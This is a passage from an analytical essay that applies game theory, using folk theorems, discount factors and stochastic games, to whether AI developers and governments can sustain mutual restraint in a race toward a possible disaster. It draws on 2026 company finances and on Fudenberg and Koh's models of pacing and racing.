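The basic results also assume that the players face the same stage game in every period, so a breach does not give the cheat a lasting technical lead, and no disaster can end the game. In AI development, current choices may change both future payoffs and the chance that the game continues.

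The theorem assumes that each player knows, before its next move, exactly what every other player did. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, relax this assumption by letting players see only a public signal that depends partly on chance. They still obtain a folk theorem, but the signal must be informative enough to distinguish one player's breach from another's. If the only sign of a breach were that the field as a whole was advancing faster than expected, developers might not know whom to punish.

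Finally, the theorem assumes that the set of players is fixed and that all of them care about later periods. New entrants break the first assumption, and a company close to bankruptcy may break the second.

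## How patient are AI companies and governments?

Four quantities determine a player's discount factor. Let r be the yearly rate at which the player discounts later benefits, h the hazard that the contest ends or that somebody replaces the player, γ the growth rate of the stakes, and Δ the length of a period in years. Compared with the same payoff today, one that is a period away is worth less by a factor of exp(−rΔ) because it comes later and by exp(−hΔ) because it may never come. It is worth more by exp(γΔ) because the stakes will have grown. Multiplying the three gives

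δ = exp(−(r + h − γ)Δ).

The hazard is a rate per year. If h is 0.5, the contest lasts two more years on average, with a 39% chance of ending within the first. The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates for any company:

| Expected length of the contest | r | h | γ | δ for Δ = one month | δ for Δ = one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
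| 2 years | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 years, costlier capital | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 1 year | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 1 year, growing stakes | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The running example requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. With yearly periods, players who expect the contest to last ten years meet this threshold easily, while those who expect it to last one year meet it only if the stakes are growing fast. With monthly periods, every row in the table meets it. The monthly factor falls below 0.5 only if r + h − γ exceeds 8.3, which roughly means that the players expect the contest to end within six weeks.

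The length of a period therefore matters more than most disagreements about the other three quantities. In practice, a period is the time rivals need to respond to a breach. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, finds the same effect among firms that fix prices. Two firms that can change their prices every month need a monthly discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep prices high. If they can change prices only once a year, they need a monthly factor of at least 0.94.

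Quick responses help less if a breach brings all its benefit at once. In the two-year row with monthly periods, restraint fails if a month of racing while others hold back is worth more than about 42, compared with 3 for a month of mutual restraint. A developer that could gain a permanent lead in a month might well value that month so highly.

### What waiting costs a company

The usual measure of a company's r is its cost of capital, the return its lenders and investors demand. The cost of capital alone is unlikely to rule out restraint. With yearly periods, no growth and no risk of an early end, restraint fails in the running example only when the interest rate exceeds 100% a year. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same limit for two firms that compete on price.

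Capital became harder to raise in late 2026. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors then valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, and also notes higher borrowing costs. OpenAI postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027. It also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic still raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.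 These changes suggest a somewhat higher r, but nothing near 100%.

The companies' spending commitments may matter more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. About half is due through 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts the company's funds before its public offering at $131 billion, and the offering raised another $81 billion. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and had annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November. OpenAI ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion in hand. Both companies need much more revenue or new investment to pay for these commitments.

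Such commitments do not necessarily make a company impatient, since a company that expected little from the 2030s would be unlikely to sign contracts running that far. But a company that held back alone could lose customers to a faster rival while still owing the same payments, which lowers S in the running example. The loss might be much smaller if every developer slowed down, because customers would have no faster rival to move to. A company that could not pay might also go bankrupt or have to sell itself, which would raise h.

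### Replacement of leaders

A chief executive who expects to leave soon may care little about a race that starts afterwards. Anthropic's leaders have unusual protection against removal. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. thezvi thinks the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Mint reports that each founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, or around 1.4% of the holdings that Financial Express lists. They would therefore keep nearly all of their shares and still gain or lose with the company's later value.

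In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days. One episode is not enough to establish how often AI companies replace their leaders, and there are too few of these companies, most of them too young, to calculate a reliable rate.

Even a known rate of turnover would not give h directly, because a company can outlast its chief executive. If the successor inherits both the policy of restraint and the rivals' expectations, the player is effectively the same. If the successor starts afresh, the old threats may have little effect. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), a study of collusion, uses lower discount factors in its examples to allow for changes in an industry's membership.

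It is also hard to tell how patient governments are. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected president again after his term ends in January 2029. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, so Xi has no fixed date by which he must leave office. An American president who cared only about his time in office would have a much shorter horizon than the country does. But a president may also care about his party, his reputation or the country's future, and we can't tell how much from election dates.

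Governments can also be slow to respond, which lengthens Δ. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. Suppose a government has the values in the table's ten-year row but needs four years to answer a breach. Its discount factor is then 0.45, compared with 0.82 if it can answer within a year. Governments that can respond by executive order may therefore sustain restraint where those that need new laws cannot.

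### Automated research as an end date

If the first developer to automate AI research gained a lead that no rival could close, the competition would in effect be over. A forecast of when AI research will be automated would then also be a forecast of h.

Amodei writes that if the trends linking computing power to capability continue for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one to two years is the average wait, h is between 0.5 and 1. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, automating AI research is the core of the company's business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

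There are also reasons to expect a longer wait. More code does not mean proportionally more scientific progress, and chip manufacture and training time limit the pace, as Amodei acknowledged. Hassabis's estimate at Davos of five to ten years would make h between 0.1 and 0.2, and someone who expected the decisive point around mid-century would set h at about 0.04. In the running example with yearly periods, restraint is possible under some of these forecasts but not others.

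Restraint also depends on whether rivals can predict exactly when the contest will end. If both know which round is the last, they will race in it whatever happened before. The threat of future racing then can't deter either from racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. If any round might be the last but none is certain to be, a developer that races always risks losing its rival's restraint in later rounds, although the chance that the contest ends first makes that loss count for less.

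Forecasting that the competition will end between March and June 2028 is close to knowing the last round, unlike forecasting that it will end some time in the next ten years. Under the narrow forecast, h stays low for a while and then rises steeply, so the rivals may expect restraint to fail near the end and abandon it much earlier.

Restraint could postpone the end date. Suppose that joint restraint extends the average wait from two years to four, with yearly periods and r at 0.1. In the running example, continued restraint is then worth about 10.2 and a breach about 6.2. Restraint would be worth only 6.6 if it didn't change the date. These figures leave out any final prize for the developer that gets there first. Such a prize would make a breach more attractive.

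Ivaldi and colleagues consider a related case in which one of two firms may make a breakthrough that drives the other out. If there is a 30% chance of this in each period, the discount factor the firms need to keep cooperating, excluding the risk of a breakthrough, rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The size of the winner's prize has no effect, because in their model a firm is just as likely to make the breakthrough whether or not it cheats. For AI developers, however, cheating means doing more research, which improves the cheat's chance of winning, so the formula probably understates the temptation to cheat.

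### Lasting growth and temporary surges

Lasting growth makes restraint easier to sustain because the later losses from a breach grow too. If every payoff in the running example increases by 50% each period, the critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.33. This matches Ivaldi and colleagues' result for two firms in a growing market. They add that growth may attract new competitors, which would make restraint less valuable.

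A temporary surge in demand, by contrast, makes restraint harder to sustain. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that keep prices high by threatening to compete if anyone undercuts them. Demand varies at random, and the firms see its current level before they set their prices. In a boom, a firm that undercuts the others captures unusually large sales. The punishment comes later, when demand will probably be closer to average, so the threatened loss doesn't grow with the temptation to undercut.

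If the running example's payoffs double for one period and then return to normal, a breach in that period gains 4 instead of 2. The later losses are unchanged, so the critical discount factor rises to 0.67. Rivals with a discount factor of 0.6 could hold back in ordinary periods but not in the period of doubled payoffs.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms can sustain collusion during a boom by lowering their prices enough to make cheating unprofitable, then raising them again afterwards. AI developers might similarly allow somewhat faster development while the prize is unusually large. But in a simpler version of the model, where firms can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, collusion breaks down whenever demand is high enough. A complete pause on AI development would be similarly all-or-nothing.

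Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their model in the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s. Later evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in concentrated industries during either booms or recessions, although prices in industries with high margins tended to move against the business cycle, as the model predicts.

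AI revenue has grown in bursts. Anthropic's rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail, and thezvi gives $16.8 billion for the third. γ would be about 3.6 if the first of these quarterly growth rates continued, and 1.5 if the second did. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, but Hindustan Times says it was then flat for two months. The newspaper links the rise to the launch of GPT-6 in September and the slowdown largely to a disappointing successor, GPT-6.2. If a strong new model brings a burst of sales, a developer may be most tempted to break restraint just before a release. A planned stock-market listing could have the same effect, because a brief lead might raise the price of the shares the company sells.

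Growth can also depend on whether the companies hold back, but the formula for δ uses the same γ in either case. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), profits grow with capability and therefore grow more slowly when both firms pace. In one example, r is 3 and profits grow at a rate of 0.5 under pacing and 1 under racing. Per unit of current profit, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, and racing without any danger is worth 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. If racing also brings a constant disaster hazard λ, its value falls to 1/(2 + λ), so pacing is better once λ exceeds 0.5.

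That threshold is the difference between the two growth rates, and r has no effect on it. In this model, more patient firms have a stronger reason to pace themselves only if the danger increases as the race continues, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years. The firms also see and respond to each other's moves immediately, so a firm that cheats has no period of undetected gain that patience would need to outweigh.

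### Why a share price cannot settle the question

A company's market value may indicate how patient its investors are. If profits grow at rate γ, investors discount them at rate r, and the business may end at rate h, the company's value is its current yearly profit divided by r + h − γ. According to thezvi, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, which implies a yearly profit of about $7.4 billion. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion, r + h − γ would be about 0.005, and the yearly discount factor would be above 0.99.

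This calculation assumes that present growth will last forever, which nobody expects. It also can't separate the three quantities. Investors who set r at 0.1, h at 0.05 and γ at 0.145 would pay the same price as investors who set them at 0.3, 1 and 1.295, even though the second group expects the business to last only a year on average. We also can't infer from the price how much of the company's value would survive a joint slowdown, or whether its managers share the investors' view.

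A developer's managers know better than outsiders how patient they are, but a developer that planned to race would have reason to claim to be patient, just as it would to endorse a slowdown.

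## Does restraint survive when capabilities accumulate and a disaster would hit everyone?

The critical discount factor of 0.5 in the running example is based on the assumption that a breach gives the company that cheats no lasting lead. In AI development, a breach might well create a lasting lead, because the company keeps the models, code and experience it gained while its rival was holding back.

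Suppose a developer that breaches once stays ahead for good. In the racing that follows, it earns 2 per period instead of 1, and its rival earns 0. The grim trigger then deters a breach only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If the lead is worth 3 per period, the same as joint restraint, the developer gains 2 when it breaches and loses nothing later, so no amount of patience can sustain restraint. But the danger of a disaster makes restraint easier to sustain, because it lowers what even the leader can expect from a race.

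### Stochastic games

Game theorists study such situations with stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A stochastic game has a state, which records everything from the past that affects present payoffs. In each period the players see the state and choose actions. The state and the actions determine the payoffs and, sometimes partly by chance, the next state. For AI, the state could record how capable each developer's best model is and whether a disaster has happened. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state.

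Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that very patient players can sustain many outcomes in these games too. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, list the theorem's three conditions. The set of achievable long-run payoffs and each player's long-run minmax payoff must not depend on the starting state. The set of achievable payoffs must also have full dimension, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players.

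An irreversible lead may violate the first two conditions. If A is permanently ahead, B may never again be able to get the payoffs it could reach from a tie, and A can guarantee itself more than before. A disaster that ends all payoffs violates both conditions, since nothing the players do afterwards can raise their payoffs above zero.

The conditions hold if leads are temporary. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) proves a folk theorem for games in which no single player can stop the others from eventually restoring any earlier state. It mentions a model of firms that gain know-how from sales and lose it through "organizational forgetting". AI would resemble that model if staff changed employers and techniques leaked quickly enough for a laggard to catch up whatever the leader did.

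A lead matters just as much when developers respond quickly. Quick responses bring δ closer to 1, but a lead that takes two years to close still takes two years, whether that is two yearly periods or 24 monthly ones. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study this case, where the periods shrink but the yearly discount rate and the speed of state changes stay the same. They also prove a folk theorem, but need a new definition of the feasible and individually rational payoffs.

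When moves are irreversible, more patience does not always help. In one of Renault and Ziliotto's examples, either of two players can end the game early and secure an average of ½. If neither does, the first player earns 1 per period for a while, and then the second earns 1 per period forever. Each must expect at least ½ to let the game go on, and together they cannot average more than 1, so each must get exactly ½. Because the changeover can happen only between whole periods, this requires δⁿ = ½ for some whole number n. The even split is therefore an equilibrium at δ = 0.5, 0.71 and 0.79, for example, but not at the values in between, and such gaps remain however close δ comes to 1. The example depends on the players receiving no coordinated random signals during play.

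### A race against a safety threshold

General theorems are therefore of little help when a lead or a disaster is permanent, and whether restraint survives depends on the details of the race. Fudenberg and Koh analyze specific cases in two preprints, dated July and September 2026.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September paper, models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past development, so it never falls. The higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

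A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster arrives with hazard λ, which may increase with how far the frontier exceeds it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If both firms pause above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability, A_j is its rival's, and α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains one unit of capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%. If both gain one unit, each firm's profit is multiplied by about 2.7. Development has no direct cost, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to go slowly.

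Fudenberg and Koh begin with Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold, whatever path led there. They compare two profiles, each of which gives both firms a speed for every possible state. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at speed 1. The pacing profile has these rules:

- Firms tied below the threshold race up to it, and firms tied on it advance together at speed g.
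- Firms tied slightly above the threshold pause until it catches up, then pace. If they are too far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead makes its best reply to this. It may wait for its rival at once, race a little further before waiting, or never stop.

Suppose both firms are pacing along the threshold and one speeds up. Its rival, now behind, races too. Because both have the same top speed and see each other's progress immediately, the firm that cheated never builds a noticeable lead, and both firms end up racing. In the running example, T falls to P, so restraint requires only that R be at least as large as P. This result depends on immediate observation, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time.

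### When each profile is an equilibrium

Theorem 1 of the paper divides the possibilities by the size of the hazard. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the division is as follows:

| Hazard λ | Which profiles are equilibria | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs, or equal to either | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
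| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff comes from the same comparison of joint pacing with joint racing that gave a threshold of 0.5 when the discount rate r was 3. Start both firms level with each other on the safety threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without danger, so each unit of current profit is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow at the rate α − β but a disaster may end them, so each unit is worth

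1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Either firm can guarantee itself at least this racing value by always racing. Its rival can't develop faster, so the firm stays at the frontier and faces the same danger as in a joint race. If the rival goes more slowly, the racing firm earns more. Pacing therefore cannot be an equilibrium if the racing value is higher than the pacing value, which happens when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing.

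The upper cutoff depends on whether a firm should race when its rival always races. A firm level with its rival gains nothing by slowing down, because the rival keeps advancing the frontier. A leader on the threshold can avoid the danger for a while by pacing, but its profits then grow at the rate gα − β instead of α − β. Pacing is worthwhile when λ exceeds the difference, (1 − g)α. The difference doesn't include β because the rival's progress lowers the leader's profit growth by β either way.

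With r = 3, each unit of current profit has these values:

| Hazard λ | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Leader paces, rival races and never catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

At a hazard of 0.75, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Consider a leader that is at the threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader slows down and the rival stops racing once it catches up, the leader gets about 0.37. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader gets 0.35, which is less than the 0.36 it would get by racing all along. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects to happen once the rival catches up.

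Above the upper cutoff, Theorem 1 rules out only the profile in which both firms race in every state, so other equilibria may still involve racing part of the time. Below the lower cutoff, its result is broader, because no Markov-perfect equilibrium has firms that start tied on the threshold pacing forever.

In this example, pacing requires a very high level of danger. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year of crossing the threshold. Slower growth makes restraint easier. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1, or yearly chances of about 5% and 10%. A disaster costs the firms in the model only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

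Restraint also has to begin in time. At a hazard of 0.75, firms that are level with each other will pause only if they are less than about 0.042 units above the threshold. Beyond that, they would lose more by pausing while the danger continues than they would gain from reaching safety. If the unit of time is a year, they reach that point after racing about a month past the threshold. Rivals who could have paced from the start may therefore be unable to return to restraint after a short race, even if both understand the danger.

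### When patience matters

If the danger stays constant, the discount rate r appears in the values of both pacing and racing, so it cancels when we compare them. Patience therefore matters only if the danger changes as the race goes on.

Fudenberg and Koh replace a rising hazard with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as the real one. It is an average of the hazards along the race, with more weight on periods whose profits are large, near in time and likely to arrive. Theorem 1 then applies with the effective hazard in place of λ, and the cutoffs stay the same.

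Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit the frontier moves past the threshold. The other values are α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Discount rate r | Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 10 | 0.33 | Racing only |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows, but an impatient firm cares mostly about the start of the race, when the hazard is still low.

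Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 under constant hazard, one cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2, because pacing firms give up less growth. Under a rising hazard, faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous too, because the gap between the frontier and the threshold grows more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller sacrifice of growth outweighs this effect when the hazard increases at a steady or slowing rate as the gap widens. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

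### Strategies that depend on the past

Markov-perfect equilibria exclude trigger strategies, because a firm may respond to its rival's lead but not to how the rival obtained it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which firms may respond to the whole history. They find that a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing under the same lower cutoff, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper one.

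Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which no strategy can produce restraint. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), both firms race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing value, so an equilibrium must give the two firms at least twice that value in total. Under these conditions, every other path gives them less. With α = 2, β = 1 and an effective hazard of 0.25, r would have to exceed 4.75, so the theorem doesn't apply to the example with r = 3.

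The discounting condition is there because a large enough gap between the firms can raise their combined profits, as the leader's gain outgrows its rival's loss. Patient firms might therefore take turns leading, and Proposition 2 shows that they sometimes can. If the hazard is constant and lies between the cutoffs, and r + λ is less than α, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives both firms more than pacing does. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, these conditions require r to be between 1 and 1.4.

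Both firms earn more in this equilibrium because they accept a danger that pacing would avoid. While one firm develops beyond the threshold, the other holds back in return for a later turn. The firms are cooperating in the game theorist's sense, but the public would be safer if they paced. Evidence that two AI companies were accommodating each other would therefore not show that they were keeping development safe.

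Another part of Theorem 2 gives an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. It applies when r exceeds α, g exceeds one half and both firms start at the threshold. A firm that pauses gives its rival a chance to slow down as well, and the rival has a reason to do so because a disaster would end its own profits too. The pausing firm can therefore count on some minimum payoff. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firms' average payoff falls below that minimum.

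This limit is weak for moderate dangers. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.9 and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a minimum above the joint racing value only when the hazard exceeds about 14. At lower hazards, the limit is the risk of an all-out race. Yet the racing profile is not a Markov-perfect equilibrium when the hazard exceeds 0.2.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, the July preprint, instead assumes that both firms develop at full speed until they stop, and that a firm that has stopped can never start again. The danger ends once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh ask how far the frontier will advance if each firm can see immediately when the other stops.

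At every moment, an active firm weighs the proportional gain in profit from going further against the hazard. The ceiling on the frontier is the point at which the hazard first equals that gain for a firm whose rival has stopped level with it. No subgame-perfect equilibrium goes past the ceiling, and backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision to the first, shows why:

1. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other reaches the ceiling alone. Going further now costs more in danger than it adds in profit, so the remaining firm stops too.
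2. Suppose both firms are still active at the ceiling. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this, face the decision in step 1 and stop at once.
3. Each firm can therefore end the race for both of them by stopping. It prefers this to going on, since going on would bring more danger and perhaps a stronger rival.

There is also a floor on how far the frontier advances, which is as far as a firm would take it if its rival stayed at the starting point. In equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it. They cannot both plan to stop at the same time below the ceiling, because each would gain by continuing alone after the other stopped.

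In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's market becomes more valuable as its technology improves, and its market share depends on how its technology compares with its rival's. When the firms' technologies are equal, further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by making the market more valuable and 0.5 by increasing the firm's share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

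| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these values, both firms stop at the ceiling. They coordinate on stopping, but far too late for their own good. Each firm counts market share taken from its rival as a gain, although the two together gain nothing when customers switch between them.

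In this model, a firm stops racing because it expects its rival to follow. It cannot threaten to race again, because stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can restart. The threat of renewed racing might then support a much earlier stop, but it might also sustain a race beyond the ceiling. AI companies can usually restart a training run, so the September model is closer to their situation on this point.

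The July model's conclusions also change if the danger remains after development stops, as it might if existing systems could escape control. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard λ, so a firm compares its gain in profit with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the example above, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the gain from going further is 0.8, so the firms never stop. A higher level of danger encourages racing, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose. The September model avoids this problem because safety can catch up while frontier development is paused.

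### Unequal firms, disputed dangers and a decisive prize

Both models assume two firms with the same abilities. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument for the ceiling extends to more firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop. The assumption that firms have equal top speeds matters more than the number of firms. In the September model, a firm's top speed never depends on its capability, so a small accidental lead does not grow by itself. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, even a small lead could widen, and a follower could no longer count on catching up when the leader waited. Pacing would still offer a leader safety, but the follower would have more reason to fear falling behind.

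In the model, the firms also agree on how large the hazard is and where the threshold lies. If they disagree about the hazard, one optimistic firm can end restraint, as in the one-shot models. In the example with r = 3, a firm that puts the constant hazard at 0.25 will race even if its rival puts it at 0.75. Disagreement about the threshold could be just as damaging, because a developer that believes safety research is well advanced may think it is pacing while its rival sees a breach.

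Others may cause a disaster even if the two firms pace. If outsiders create a constant hazard μ that the firms cannot affect, pacing and racing both lose value. Pacing is then better only if racing adds at least (1 − g)(α − β) on top of μ. With the earlier numbers and μ = 0.4, the total hazard during a race would have to reach 0.9 instead of 0.5. This gives some support to American developers who say they can't slow down while others continue regardless.

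Safety progress in the model does not depend on what the firms do. If pacing freed researchers and computing power for safety work, the threshold would rise faster and the firms would give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 under pacing would reduce the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4. But some safety research may require the most capable models, in which case pacing could slow safety progress.

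Fudenberg and Koh also assume that r exceeds α − β, meaning that profits in a joint race grow more slowly than the firms discount them. This keeps the value of an endless race finite. Anthropic's revenue grew at annual rates well over 100% in 2026, far above any ordinary cost of capital. The assumption therefore fits a mature industry better than the present one, unless investors expect growth to slow soon.

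Finally, in both models profits rise smoothly with capability, and no firm wins outright. Suppose instead that the first firm to reach capability K wins a prize so large that the profits earned along the way hardly matter, and that a coin toss decides the winner if both arrive together. From a level start, racing takes K units of time to reach K, and pacing takes K/g. Racing gives a firm a better discounted chance of the prize than pacing does whenever λ is below r(1 − g)/g.

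With r = 3 and g = 0.5, the lower cutoff would then rise from 0.5 to 3. Patience would matter even under constant hazard, because an impatient firm dislikes waiting longer for the prize. At r = 0.1, the cutoff would be only 0.1, so very patient rivals could still pace towards a decisive prize if racing were moderately dangerous.

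## Would a rival carry out the threat to resume racing?

Suppose two developers are both limiting their pace and one speeds up. The other has threatened to race in return, but if joint racing could end in disaster for both, carrying out the threat seems to go against its own interests.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the threat to resume racing is still believable if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the upper cutoff in Theorem 1. Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, and when the hazard is within that limit, slowing down would lose the firm at least as much in profit as it gained in safety.

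Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α = 2 and safety advances at g = 0.5, so the limit is 1. A leader on the threshold that paces for 0.2 units of time is then 0.1 units less capable than if it had raced, which lowers its later profit by 18%. If the hazard never exceeds 0.75, pacing raises its chance of survival by at most 16%, so its expected profit is at least about 5% lower than if it had raced.

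### When pacing needs the threat

Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 assumes that the hazard stays within this limit and that the firms start level on the threshold. The firms can then sustain permanent pacing in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing, both at the start and at every capability they would later reach. The grim trigger is enough to sustain it, and no credible punishment is harsher, because a firm can always secure the joint-racing payoff by racing.

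The result also covers firms with different profits, provided that each firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of at least α and its rival's progress never does. Suppose joint progress raises A's profit at a rate of 1 and B's at 1.6, perhaps because B loses fewer customers when A improves. With g = 0.5 and a constant hazard, A prefers joint pacing once the hazard reaches 0.5, but B prefers it only once the hazard reaches 0.8. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing therefore fails even though each firm believes the other's threat.

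If a constant hazard is above (1 − g)α, the threat to race forever is not credible, but pacing no longer needs it. Under the pacing profile, a firm that speeds up gains no lasting lead, because its rival races until it catches up. The extra danger is then enough to deter the firm from speeding up.

When the hazard rises during a race, its highest value can exceed the limit while the effective hazard, the weighted average used in Theorem 1, stays below it. Proposition 3 does not cover that case, but pacing is still possible under Theorem 1 if the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff.

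These results would need changing if each racing company added to the danger, for instance because each might lose control of its own system. A punisher would then make a disaster more likely by racing. With constant hazards, the same calculation shows that it would still race if the hazard it added were below (1 − g)α, assuming it counts only its own lost profits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft on technology races between states, points out that actors who care about safety may be unable to threaten unsafe racing credibly. Such an actor might instead promise to help the safest developer if another one abandoned restraint. If the promise deterred developers from doing so, the actor would never have to spend anything.

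### Would both sides rather forgive?

A threat can be subgame perfect and still be doubtful if the rivals can talk after a breach. In the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the grim trigger gives both developers 1 per period after B breaches, while forgiveness would give both 3. B could propose that they overlook the breach, and A would gain by agreeing. But if B expects A to agree, it can gain 2 extra units by breaching and lose nothing later, so A's willingness to forgive undermines restraint.

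To meet this objection, Farrell and Maskin require an equilibrium to be weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that it never leads to a situation in which both players would be better off switching to another part of the same plan. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same idea. The grim trigger fails because its plan includes both joint restraint and joint racing, and both players prefer restraint. Permanent racing from the outset passes because the plan contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also compares an equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones, which rules out permanent racing if patient rivals have a better plan that passes the weak test.

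The objection has less force against Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile. Under this profile, when the two firms are tied above the threshold, they pause or race, whichever is better for both, so they have no reason to renegotiate that choice. This leniency is safe because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can match it. If a firm could build a hidden lead, its rival would need a punishment that outweighed the gain.

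### Making the breaker give up ground

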